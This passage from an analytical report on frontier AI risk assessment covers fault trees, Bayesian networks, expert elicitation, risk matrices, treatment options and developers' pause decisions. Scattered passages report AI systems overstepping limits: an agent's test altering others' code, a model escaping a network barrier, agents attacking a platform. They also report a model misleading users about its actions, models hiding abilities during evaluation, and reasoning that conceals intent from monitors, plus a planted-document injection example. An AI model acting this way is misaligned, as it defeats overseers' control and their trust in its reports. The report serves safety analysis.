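chance of the top event = 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000 a week

The analyst can also look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that are enough to produce the top event. This tree has two, and the one in which somebody switches off the filter accounts for about 60% of the risk. The developer would therefore reduce the risk more by locking the filter on than by improving how it reads links.

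An event tree works forwards from an event and branches at each safeguard. Suppose the harmful change is now in the other team's code. Tests catch it 90% of the time. If they don't, the company releases the product to a few customers first, and that trial catches 80% of the remaining cases. There are three outcomes:

- The tests catch the change: 90%.
- A few customers receive the faulty product: 10% × 80% = 8%.
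- All customers receive it: 10% × 20% = 2%.

An event tree helps estimate severity as well as likelihood, because each branch ends in a different amount of harm. Combining the two trees gives the chance that all customers receive the faulty product, which is 0.001 × 0.02, or 2 in 100,000 a week. That is about 1 in 1,000 a year.

Campos and colleagues describe this combination as the basis of risk modelling in nuclear power and aviation. Its first large-scale use was the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. The method suits reactors because engineers know the parts and can record how often each one fails. Koessler and Schuett thought that fault and event trees alone might be too simplistic for catastrophic AI risks, in which technical, economic and political events interact.

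### Bayesian networks

The fault tree calculation multiplied probabilities as if the causes were unrelated. But an engineer in a hurry might both switch off the filter and skim the review. A Bayesian network can represent that connection using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and a table for each effect that gives its probability under every combination of its causes.

The team could add a cause called "deadline week", which applies one week in five, with arrows to the filter and the review. The new tables might look like this:

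| | Deadline week | Other weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Filter fails | 17% | 2% |
| Reviewer misses the change | 42% | 2% |

The safeguards' average failure rates over the year are still 5% and 10%, as in the fault tree. But the two failures now tend to happen together, so the weekly chance of the top event rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 3 in 1,000. A developer that tested each safeguard separately would measure both failure rates correctly but underestimate the risk by nearly two-thirds.

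Analysts can also update a network with new evidence. If an auditor learns that the reviewer missed a harmful change last week, the chance that it was a deadline week rises from 20% to 84%, and the chance that the filter also failed rises from 5% to about 15%. For a frontier developer, the evidence might be a red-team result or a report of an attack.

The main drawback of a Bayesian network is the size of its probability tables. An effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations, and nobody has data for most of them. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they are poorly suited to situations where attackers respond to a safeguard, the developer responds to the attackers, and so on.

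### What STPA adds

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which IEC 31010 does not include, treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst looks for instructions that would be dangerous in some circumstances, even if every component works as designed.

The team first states which losses it wants to prevent. It then draws a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system, which instructions they give and what information they receive in return. For each instruction, the team considers whether harm could follow if the person or program in control fails to give it, gives it in the wrong circumstances, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Finally, the team works out why these failures might happen. Often the person or program in control has an outdated picture of the system.

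The fault tree has no branch for the case in the previous section, in which the agent wrote a test that changed other teams' code when the release system ran it. In STPA, "run this test" is an instruction from the release system. The instruction is unsafe when the test's author has narrower permissions than the release system, which has no information about the author. The remedy is to run the agent's tests with only the agent's permissions.

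The same analysis can include managers and the instructions they give. For example, an instruction to widen the agent's access becomes dangerous if the manager doesn't know that reviewers have fallen behind. The other techniques could include this kind of problem, but they don't lead the team to look for it.

STPA takes considerable effort and produces no probabilities. A developer could use it first to find the paths to harm, then estimate the chances of the most serious ones with a fault tree or a Bayesian network.

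### Asking experts with the Delphi technique

All these diagrams need numbers, and for catastrophic misuse most of the numbers have to come from expert judgement. The Delphi technique is a way to collect them without letting the most senior person in the room decide the answer:

1. A facilitator writes precise questions and sends the experts the same evidence.
2. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons, preferably with a low, a central and a high estimate.
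3. The facilitator circulates the answers and reasons without names.
4. The experts revise their answers, and the facilitator repeats the process until the answers settle or the agreed number of rounds is over.

Experts need a question specific enough that they all estimate the same quantity. They would each interpret "How dangerous is this model?" differently. A more specific question is "If 100 science graduates attempted this task with the model's help, how many would complete it within six months?", though it is still hard to answer.

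Experts can agree after several rounds and still be wrong, since they may have read the same few papers. The result also depends on how the facilitator combines their answers. Suppose that half the experts put a probability at 1 in 100 and half at 1 in a million. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 1 in 10,000. The facilitator can therefore change the result 50-fold through the choice of method, so a developer should choose the method in advance and publish the spread of answers.

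### A worked misuse estimate

The following calculation is invented, including all the numbers, and doesn't describe any real weapon or model. It estimates how much a model adds to the yearly frequency of a catastrophic attack:

added frequency = attempts a year × share of actors who get usable help × (chance of success with help − chance of success without help)

Suppose there are 2 attempts a year and 30% of the actors get past the safeguards and obtain usable help. Each attempt has a 3 in 100,000 chance of success with help and a 1 in 100,000 chance without it. The result is:

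2 × 0.3 × (3 − 1) in 100,000 = 1.2 in 100,000 a year

The chance of success with help is the hardest input to estimate, because no one has watched a large number of such attempts. Suppose that reasonable experts would accept any value from 1.5 to 15 in 100,000:

| Chance of success with help | Added frequency a year |
|---|---|
| 1.5 in 100,000 | 0.3 in 100,000 |
| 3 in 100,000 | 1.2 in 100,000 |
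| 15 in 100,000 | 8.4 in 100,000 |

A tenfold range in one judgement produces a 28-fold range in the result. This happens because the formula subtracts the chance of success without help, which removes most of the lowest value but very little of the highest. Better evidence on the other two inputs would hardly narrow the range in the result.

Monte Carlo simulation estimates how likely different results are within a range. The analyst gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, which describes its possible values and how likely they are. A computer then draws a random value for each input from its distribution, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times.

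If the analyst treats each equal proportional step between 1.5 and 15 as equally likely and keeps the other inputs fixed, the simulation gives a median of about 2.2 in 100,000 a year and a mean of about 2.9. About 90% of the results fall between 0.4 and 7.4. If the developer's limit were 5 in 100,000, about one run in five would exceed it, even though the single estimate of 1.2 is well below it. The simulation only works out what the analyst's assumptions imply, so it adds no evidence about attackers, and a different distribution would give different percentages.

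The formula also assumes that the model doesn't attract new attackers, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal whether that assumption is wrong. If the model's release raised the number of attempts from 2 to 4 a year, and the new attackers were like the existing ones, the total frequency would rise from 2 to 6.4 in 100,000. The model would then add 4.4 in 100,000, more than three times the original estimate.

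Severity needs a separate estimate. Suppose that 90% of successful attacks would kill 10 people, 9% would kill 1,000 and 1% would kill a million. The average is about 10,100 deaths, and the rarest outcome accounts for 99% of it. An analyst who described only the typical attack would miss almost all the expected harm. The developer should therefore report the whole distribution, which it can also compare with an F-N line.

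### Attempts to estimate AI risk

Wisakanto and colleagues adapt probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear and aerospace approach, to general-purpose AI. They consider precise probabilities unrealistic where there is no history of failures, so assessors choose broad bands, each covering roughly an order of magnitude. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, summarise the scheme as a ten-level matrix, which combines likelihood with severity on a scale from marginal to globally catastrophic. The likelihood comes from a short formula:

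chance of harm = chance that the capability exists × chance of misuse if it exists × chance of harm if somebody misuses it

Bands prevent false precision in each input, but multiplying the inputs still compounds their uncertainty. If an assessor puts the three chances at 0.1 to 1, 0.01 to 0.1 and 0.001 to 0.01, the product can be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000.

To find the scenarios, assessors work through a system's capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances, and the parts of society it could affect. They imagine one aspect at a time at its highest plausible level, holding the others fixed. They then trace paths forwards from the system to a harm and backwards from a harm to the system. In one example, an attacker plants a document in an AI system's reference library. The system later retrieves the document, follows its hidden instructions and sends confidential data to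 the attacker.

Wisakanto and colleagues favour breadth over depth because they consider a rough answer to an important question more useful than a precise answer to a minor one. Their workbook records the assumptions and combines the results in a report card. The method suits a developer that wants to compare many kinds of harm. It is less suitable for deciding whether one safeguard is strong enough, because halving the risk would often leave it in the same band.

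Murray and colleagues have worked on the narrower problem of turning benchmark results into probabilities. Their first pilot used a scenario in which a cybercrime group sends targeted fraudulent emails to an S&P 500 company, installs malware and steals money or data. They divided the scenario into six parts and studied only one, the chance that the group successfully develops and deploys the malware.

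The study used five of the 40 tasks in Cybench. The fastest human team took 7 minutes on the easiest and 330 minutes on the hardest. For each task, cybersecurity experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest the group's model could solve. The experts started from professional forecasters' estimate that the group would have a 25% chance without a model.

The workshop lasted two hours and used the IDEA protocol, a modified form of Delphi. Participants discuss the question to clear up misunderstandings, and the organisers average the final answers without seeking a consensus. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss and two and a half to revise.

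With the models of the time, which included OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the estimates rose from 25% to between 30% and 35%. For a model that could solve the hardest Cybench tasks, they rose to between 40% and 65%. The 30% to 35% range is of little use for assessing the systems of 2026 because it is based on those older models.

The evidence is thin, even for its date. Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts, seven of whom answered every question, and excluded the answers of two who had misunderstood the task. The experts disagreed widely. They also assumed the criminals already had full use of the model, so the estimates leave out the effect of safeguards on access. The pilot is useful mainly for showing that experts can answer such a question but need more time and a benchmark closer to the real activity.

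In their later methodology, Murray and colleagues extend the approach to whole scenarios in six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate the risk with little or no use of AI.
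4. Choose measurable indicators, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how those indicators should change the estimates.
6. Combine everything with Monte Carlo simulation.

The result is a statement such as "there is an X% chance that damage will exceed $Y in a year", which a developer can compare with a limit. A companion study applied the method to nine models of cyber risk and found that AI increased the risk across the types of attack. In some scenarios AI gave attackers new abilities, and in others it let them work faster or made it easier for novices to start. A safeguard that slows mass attacks might therefore do little against a skilled group with one target.

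Rodriguez and colleagues, whose work Murray and colleagues describe, used a different measure, the cost of an attack. They drew on more than 12,000 real incidents of AI-assisted cyberattacks, looked for stages that take at least 10% of an attacker's resources, and estimated how much AI reduces the cost of those stages. Cost is easier to observe than the probability of a catastrophe, but someone still has to estimate how many more attacks the savings would cause. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes work by Righetti that starts from capability tests and uses historical studies, expert judgement and forecasts to estimate the likelihood and damage of bioterrorism.

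By September 2026 the field had no agreed method for estimating AI risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on whether fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks or something else best suits a given AI risk. Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, even though an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Correcting this is laborious because the number of pairs that could be related grows from ten with five inputs to 45 with ten inputs.

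Few people are expert in both AI and a second field such as biological weapons, so some researchers have prompted language models to answer as experts. The models' estimates so far have been coherent and have changed in plausible directions, but nobody has shown that they are accurate. Using AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems is also circular. A developer could reasonably use the models to test whether its questions are clear, but it would need much better evidence before relying on their estimates to decide whether a release is safe.

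### The dispute over quantifying unprecedented harm

Critics of these estimates have a strong case. The "1.2 in 100,000" in the worked example rests on a judgement that could reasonably have been ten times higher, yet it looks like a measurement. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a numerical score can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use it to compare very different risks. Adding detail can make this worse. If experts guessed every input, a model with 40 inputs may be harder to check than one with four and no more accurate, even though it looks more scientific.

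The absence of past catastrophes also provides little guidance. If an event has not happened in 30 years under constant conditions, the 95% upper confidence limit on its yearly probability is about 10%, which is thousands of times higher than the estimate in the example. Conditions have not been constant either, because few of those 30 years included capable AI.

An estimate also leaves out any path to harm that nobody thought of. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggested that many current methods may in effect give only a lower bound on the risk. Most current models describe one likely attack against a fixed defence, so they can become outdated within months as attackers adapt to new safeguards.

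A model may also recognise an evaluation and hide an ability. The developer will then enter too low a number into the simulation, and the error will carry through to the result. Running the simulation 10,000 times instead of 1,000 won't help. Widening the input range might, but only if the developer has some idea of how much the model could be hiding.

Supporters of quantification accept much of this. Murray and colleagues reply that qualitative labels contain the same guesses in a form that is harder to examine. If a developer says that a model does not "significantly" increase a risk, an outsider can't tell whether "significantly" means by 5% or by a factor of five, and no later event could clearly prove the claim wrong. If the developer instead predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage stays level, outsiders can see that the risk model needs correcting.

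This is the better argument, provided that the developer publishes ranges and the assumptions behind them. In the worked example, the calculation exposed the one judgement responsible for the 28-fold range, which the label "low risk" would have hidden. It also showed where to focus the next month of research. Estimates can help developers choose between safeguards even when the absolute values are wrong. Two models might put yearly damage at $10 million and $500 million, yet both predict a larger reduction from the same safeguard.

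Supporters can't fully answer the problem of validation, however. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but there are no past AI catastrophes to compare a model with, and waiting for some would defeat the model's purpose. Analysts can check a model's smaller predictions and see whether models built on different assumptions agree. These checks can expose a bad model, but passing them doesn't show that a model is accurate about an event that has never happened.

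A developer may be able to avoid estimating the likelihood of some harms. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a proposal to seek firm guarantees against categorically unacceptable events and use probabilities for the remaining risks. For example, if the machine running a model has no connection to any network, the developer needn't estimate how often the model would copy itself over the internet, though it still has to check that the machine stays disconnected. Few such guarantees are available for a model that millions of people use.

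People who receive an estimate should also treat high and low results differently, because the paths a developer has not modelled can only add to the total. If the modelled paths already exceed the developer's limit, it has good reason to act even though the estimate is incomplete. A result below the limit is much weaker evidence. Suppose the limit is 5 in 100,000 a year and the modelled paths add up to 4 in 100,000. To claim that it meets the limit, the developer has to argue that all the unmodelled paths, including those it has never thought of, together add less than 1 in 100,000.

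## Deciding whether a risk is acceptable and how to reduce it

Once a developer has estimated a risk, it compares the estimate with its criteria, the step ISO calls risk evaluation. In clause 6.4.4, ISO lists five decisions that can follow:

- **Do nothing further.** The risk is small enough to leave alone.
- **Consider treatment.** The risk is too high, so the developer looks for ways to change it.
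- **Analyse further.** The evidence is too weak to support a decision, so the developer runs more tests or asks more experts.
- **Maintain existing controls.** The risk is acceptable only because of safeguards already in place, and the developer has to keep them working.
- **Reconsider objectives.** The developer asks whether it should still pursue the plan that creates the risk.

Maintaining controls is easily confused with doing nothing. Suppose a developer bases a decision on a risk estimate that assumes a filter stops most dangerous requests. If the developer later relaxes the filter because customers complain, that decision no longer holds.

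ISO 31000 does not list stopping among the decisions that can follow risk evaluation. A developer can still decide to stop by reconsidering its objectives or, at the treatment stage, by avoiding the risk. Some companies have made the option more explicit. In their 2025 memo, Ziosi and colleagues report that Meta tied its thresholds to three outcomes, which were to stop development, not release the model, or release it. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed for further assessment if the company could not show that a risk was below a threshold. Allowing more assessment is sensible, but it could continue for months while customers keep using the model. The developer should state in advance how long the assessment may take and whether the model will stay in use during that time.

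### Comparing the estimate with the limit

In the previous section's invented example, misuse of a model would add catastrophic attacks at an estimated frequency of 1.2 in 100,000 a year. Suppose, for simplicity, that every successful attack kills 1,000 people and that the developer limits added attacks of that size to 1 in 100,000 a year. The estimate is above the limit, so the model does not meet it.

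However, the range of reasonable estimates ran from 0.3 to 8.4 in 100,000, which straddles the limit. Under the assumptions of the earlier simulation, about three-quarters of the results exceed the limit. A manager who wants to release the model could still cite the low end of the range, and a critic the high end. The developer therefore needs to set a rule, before the results arrive, for how much of the range must fall below the limit.

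Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should include a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues write in their 2026 review that this margin should allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, weaknesses in the assessment, and the chance that someone gets around the safeguards. They find that developers often leave the margin out. With a strict margin, even the top of the range in the example would have to fall below 1 in 100,000.

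A model can pass every such comparison and still pose too much risk in total. Some organisations add their risks together, giving extra weight to the worst ones. Others accept a risk if they have reduced other risks by at least as much ("globally at least equivalent"). Ziosi and colleagues consider it unresolved whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a whole model. If the risk is catastrophic, it probably should. Otherwise a developer could use the fraud its model prevents to justify the help it gives someone planning a pandemic.

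### How risk matrices mislead

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each box has a rating, and the team places each risk in a box. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommended matrices to AI developers, and the EU code accepts them as a format for risk estimates. But Cox's 2008 critique, which Ziosi and colleagues cite, showed that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. This invented matrix does so:

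| Frequency a year | Up to 100 deaths | 100 to 10,000 deaths | More than 10,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 1,000 | Medium | High | High |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Low | Medium | High |
| Less than 1 in 100,000 | Low | Low | Medium |

An attack that would kill 200 people, with a frequency of 1.2 in 100,000 a year, rates as medium, while one that would kill 9,000 people, with a frequency of 0.9 in 100,000 a year, rates as low. The attack rated low is three-quarters as likely but 45 times as deadly, so its expected death toll is about 34 times as high.

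The last column has no upper limit, so 20,000 deaths and a billion deaths get the same rating if they are equally likely. The ratings also depend on how the team divides up its risks. An attack that would kill 1,000 people, with a frequency of 9 in 100,000, is a medium risk. If the team splits it into ten scenarios with a frequency of 0.9 in 100,000 each, it gets ten low risks, although the total risk is unchanged.

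A developer can still use a matrix to give its board a rough picture of its risks, but it should decide whether a risk is acceptable by comparing the estimate and its range with the limit.

### The seven treatment options

If the risk is too high, the developer moves on to treatment. In clause 6.5.2, ISO gives seven options, which an organisation can combine:

| Option | Example for a developer | Does it reduce harm to outsiders? |
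|---|---|---|
| Avoid the risk | Don't train or release the model | Yes, for the activity that stops |
| Take or increase the risk for an opportunity | Release early to win customers | No |
| Remove the source | Keep dangerous material out of the training data | Yes, if the model can't regain the ability |
| Change the likelihood | Filter answers and verify users | Yes, while the controls hold |
| Change the consequences | Pay for better detection of outbreaks | Partly |
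| Share the risk | Buy insurance | Not directly |
| Retain the risk by informed decision | Release the model with some risk remaining | No |

Sharing a risk works well when the loss is financial. If an attack kills 1,000 people, a payment can support their families but can't undo the deaths, and a large enough catastrophe might leave the insurer unable to pay. Insurance could reduce the risk indirectly if the insurer required better safeguards before covering the developer. In that case, the developer should count the safeguards as the treatment.

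An organization that retains a risk "by informed decision" may be deciding for other people. A mining company can accept a risk to its own equipment, but a developer's board that accepts a risk of mass casualties does so on behalf of people who never agreed to it and mostly don't know about it. ISO recommends that stakeholders be aware of the remaining risk, but people can be aware of a risk without consenting to it. A developer can't avoid this problem entirely, because any release leaves some risk. It can, however, choose to retain only risks below a limit that outsiders helped to set, and leave decisions about larger ones to a public authority.

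Taking more risk for gain is even harder to defend. Suppose the $100 billion company from the first section could earn an extra $500 million by releasing its model early, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. Its own expected loss is a thousandth of its value, or $100 million, so the release looks profitable to the company. But the expected damage to everyone is $1 billion, twice the gain. Users might also benefit from the early release by more than the company earns, but the developer would have to show that separately.

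### The order of preference in Guide 51

ISO 31000 doesn't rank the seven options, but Guide 51 has an order of preference for reducing risk. A designer should first make the product inherently safe, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for users. The reasoning is that a safe design is likely to stay safe, whereas even a good guard can fail and people may ignore instructions.

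The closest equivalent to safe design for an AI model is keeping dangerous material out of its training data. Ziosi and colleagues report emerging evidence that this can robustly keep models from learning complex scientific subjects, though it works less well for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. This is encouraging for reducing the risk of biological weapons, which require a lot of specialised knowledge. But filtering is expensive and makes mistakes, and a user may be able to supply the missing knowledge. Campos and colleagues point out that a model that can read long documents may become dangerous through what it learns during a conversation.

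Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is in practice closer to a guard than to safe design, even though the refusal is part of the model, because attackers can get past it. One public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. Developers have also tried "unlearning", which aims to remove an ability after training, but attackers can often bring the ability back with further training or clever prompting.

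Other guards sit outside the model, such as filters, user checks and barriers between a model and the internet. Monitoring is another, but it reduces harm only if a person or system acts on what it detects. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes an OpenAI system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system breaks down, it blocks all requests to the models until engineers restore it, which is how a good guard should fail. OpenAI at first applied the system only to research on its frontier models.

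Information for users is even less effective against misuse than against factory accidents. A saw operator has a reason to read a warning because he wants to avoid injury, but an attacker intends to cause the harm.

Campos and colleagues note that few safeguards exist for the most serious AI risks, so the model's capability is often the main thing a developer can still change. If the available safeguards can't reduce the risk to an acceptable level, the developer may have to make the model less capable or not release it.

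### Reducing the risk in the worked example

Suppose that the developer adds a strict check on who can use the model for advanced biology. It expects the share of would-be attackers who get usable help to fall from 30% to 3%. The added frequency becomes:

2 × 0.03 × (3 − 1) in 100,000 = 0.12 in 100,000 a year

The range falls to between 0.03 and 0.84 in 100,000, so even its upper end is now below the limit. The remaining risk is called the residual risk.

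The developer still needs evidence for the 3% estimate. If a red team makes 100 independent attempts to get past all the safeguards and fails every time, the developer can be about 95% confident that the success rate is below 3% for attackers like the red team. Real attackers may be more skilled or more patient, so the test supports the estimate but doesn't prove it.

The check also changes only one input. In the earlier variation, the model's release doubled the number of attempts. If that happened and the new attackers went ahead even when the model refused to help, the model would add 2.24 in 100,000 a year despite the check, more than twice the limit. The developer would then have to find out why the release attracts attackers.

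### Why layers of control don't simply multiply

Developers often put several safeguards one behind another, an approach called defence in depth. Suppose that two layers each let 10% of attacks through. If they fail independently, 1% of attacks get past both. But suppose that in a fifth of cases, whatever defeats one layer also defeats the other, because both rely on the same method of spotting dangerous requests. The layers are independent in the remaining cases, so the share that gets through is:

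(0.2 × 0.1) + (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.028, or 2.8%

Each layer still stops 90% of attacks when the developer tests it alone, but the pair lets through almost three times as many as expected. A third layer with the same weakness would only reduce the share of attacks that get through to about 2.1%, and more such layers could not bring it below 2%. The developer would do better to add one safeguard of a different kind.

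The worked example has the same problem, because the reduction from 30% to 3% is correct only if the new check, which lets 10% through, is independent of the old safeguards, which let 30% through. Suppose instead that a fifth of the people who pass the check always defeat the old safeguards too, and the rest defeat them 30% of the time. The combined share is then 4.4%. The central estimate becomes 0.18 in 100,000, which still meets the limit, but the top of the range rises to 1.2 in 100,000, which does not.

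An incident at OpenAI illustrates how one layer of protection can fail while a different kind works. In September 2026, a configuration error let a model in training get past the company's network barrier and contact an outside chatbot. According to The Insider, OpenAI said that a second model, which was monitoring the first, detected this.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company's monitors depend partly on a model's written reasoning, and that a model is harder to monitor if that reasoning leaves out its intention to cheat. A model that had learned to hide its intentions could therefore defeat both the safety training and the monitor. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to escape the whole containment system. This is a better test than checking each barrier separately because it can reveal failures that occur together.

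### Weighing costs against extreme losses

ISO suggests choosing a treatment by balancing its benefits against its costs, but says the justification should go beyond economics and include the organisation's obligations, its voluntary commitments and stakeholders' views. Cost-benefit analysis works reasonably well for a road junction, where engineers have years of accident records, but it is hard to do well when most of the expected harm comes from an event that has never happened.

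The access check in the worked example lowers the added frequency by 1.08 in 100,000 a year. An analyst might value each death prevented at £2 million, as in the earlier nuclear example. The benefit then depends on how many people a successful attack would kill:

| Assumption | Average deaths per attack | Yearly benefit of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Every attack kills 1,000 people | 1,000 | £21,600 |
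| 1% of attacks kill a million, most kill 10 | 10,100 | About £218,000 |
| 1% of attacks kill a billion, most kill 10 | About 10 million | About £216 million |

Under the first assumption, the check isn't worth one engineer's salary, even though the model doesn't meet the developer's limit without it. Under the last, it would be worth hiring hundreds of engineers. The result varies 10,000-fold depending on what analysts assume about the outcome they understand least.

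Including even rarer outcomes may not produce a stable average either. If attacks become only five times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, each increase adds twice as much to the expected toll as the one before. The total then depends mostly on the largest attack the analyst includes. The £2 million figure also stops being meaningful at this scale, because it is a value for small changes in the risk each person faces. Multiplying it by a billion deaths leaves out the collapse of the hospitals, governments and markets that survivors would need.

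Comparing costs and benefits is more useful for choosing between safeguards. If two safeguards reduce the frequency of the same attack, the developer can work out which gives the larger reduction per pound without knowing how many people the attack would kill. It can then use the limit to decide whether the reduction is enough.

### Choosing under deep uncertainty

Analysts call uncertainty "deep" when experts can't agree on the probabilities or on how the parts of a problem interact. One rule for such cases is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A developer that followed this rule could hardly release anything, because someone can imagine a catastrophe for almost any model.

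A more practical rule is to look for an option that stays within the limit under every assumption that reasonable experts would defend. For the worked example, the comparison looks like this, with all results in attacks per 100,000 years:

| Option | Chance of success with help: 1.5 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 15 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release as planned | 0.3 | 1.2 | 8.4 |
| Add the check, if it fails independently | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
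| Add the check, if it partly fails with the old safeguards | 0.04 | 0.18 | 1.2 |
| Hold the model back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The limit is 1. Releasing the model as planned meets it in only one column. Adding the check meets it in all three columns if the safeguards fail independently, but not if they partly fail together. The developer can use this table even if the experts don't agree on one probability. The table also shows that the developer should find out before release whether one method of attack defeats both safeguards.

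The rule gives a lot of influence to whoever chooses the range of assumptions. A developer that excluded the pessimistic column would get a convenient answer, so people outside the company should help set the range. The rule also favours steps the developer can reverse. A trial with a few hundred verified users costs some revenue, but the company can end it if an assumption proves wrong.

### Anthropic's change to its pledge to pause

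Avoiding a risk, for example by pausing development, is often the most expensive treatment for a company. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic removed that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

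Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, since the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive's remark in TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

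Anthropic kept some narrower commitments. If it has a significant lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies. If that comparison with other companies plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

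The collective action argument is that the world could become less safe if one developer stops. Suppose that developer's models add 1.2 in 100,000 to the annual risk of a catastrophe and its competitors' models add 5 in 100,000. If the developer stops and nothing else changes, the total falls from 6.2 to 5. Stopping increases the total risk only if the competitors' models then add more than 6.2, for instance because the competitors face less pressure to improve their safeguards. This could happen, but a developer that relies on the argument should explain why it expects such a large effect. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

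The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that a company loses trust when it walks back its promises, even when it has a strong reason. A pledge to pause matters most when competition makes pausing painful. If a company withdraws the pledge then, outsiders have less reason to rely on its next one. Every other developer can also cite its competitors as a reason to withdraw its own pledge. The remaining commitments don't fully solve this, because Anthropic says that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether their conditions apply.

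A pledge that Anthropic expected to break might have been worse than none, because it would have tempted managers to call weak safeguards adequate. People should also be able to correct a policy that isn't working. The new version is probably a more honest account of what the company would do, but it leaves outsiders with less protection, because Anthropic no longer has a rule that would stop it regardless of what its competitors did.

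### OpenAI's pauses and the model it held back

OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the slowdown to an attack by the company's agents on the Hugging Face platform in July, and to early evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's safety framework. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety.

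The model got past the network barrier on 20 September. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

In the same period OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that the model fell short of the company's standard for staying within its permissions and was more inclined to mislead users about what it had done. These faults make each other worse, because a user who gets a false report can't tell that the model exceeded its permissions.

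In ISO's terms, OpenAI avoided the risks of releasing that version publicly, but not the risks of having built the model, such as theft or internal misuse. Origo adds that OpenAI may use the model's base for further training, so the decision applies only to one product, not to the line of development behind it.

The training pauses were temporary, and are easier to understand as a way to limit exposure while OpenAI treated the risk. By pausing, OpenAI went beyond what ISO 31000 recommends. The value of such a pause depends on what changes before work resumes. In September, OpenAI treated the risk by removing a known route to the internet. A company that waited 11 days and restarted with the same network would only have postponed the risk.

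OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. In November, OpenAI wrote that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. An assessor could check whether any model has failed such a review and, if so, what happened to it.

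These events weaken the claim that no company can slow down alone. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its pause hurt its competitive position and that it acted without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. After dropping its pledge, Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, and said that the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. But a delay of a few weeks sets a developer back much less than one of a year or more, which it might need if it had no adequate safeguard.

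OpenAI now proposes common standards that would require every company to show that its safeguards are adequate whenever its models are about to pass a set level of capability. This would reduce the disadvantage that careful companies face. InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

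## When to reassess: intervals, triggers and monitoring

ISO recommends ongoing monitoring and periodic review but doesn't say how often either should happen. A developer therefore has to decide which events call for a new assessment and how long it may go without one if none of those events occurs. It also has to decide what to monitor between assessments and who may stop the work when something looks wrong.

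A frontier developer may change its models every few weeks, so a yearly review may not be enough. But if it repeated the whole assessment after every change, the work would become hurried and few people would read the results. A workable schedule has a few full assessments with lighter tests between them, and rules for when a light test must lead to a full one.

### Points at which the risk changes

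The risk from a model can change at eight points, some of which come long before release or long after it:

| Point | What changes | What to settle before going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The company commits money to a more capable model | Which safeguards will the model need, and will they be ready? |
| During training | Capabilities grow, and the model may already be using tools | Is the partly trained model ahead of the forecast? |
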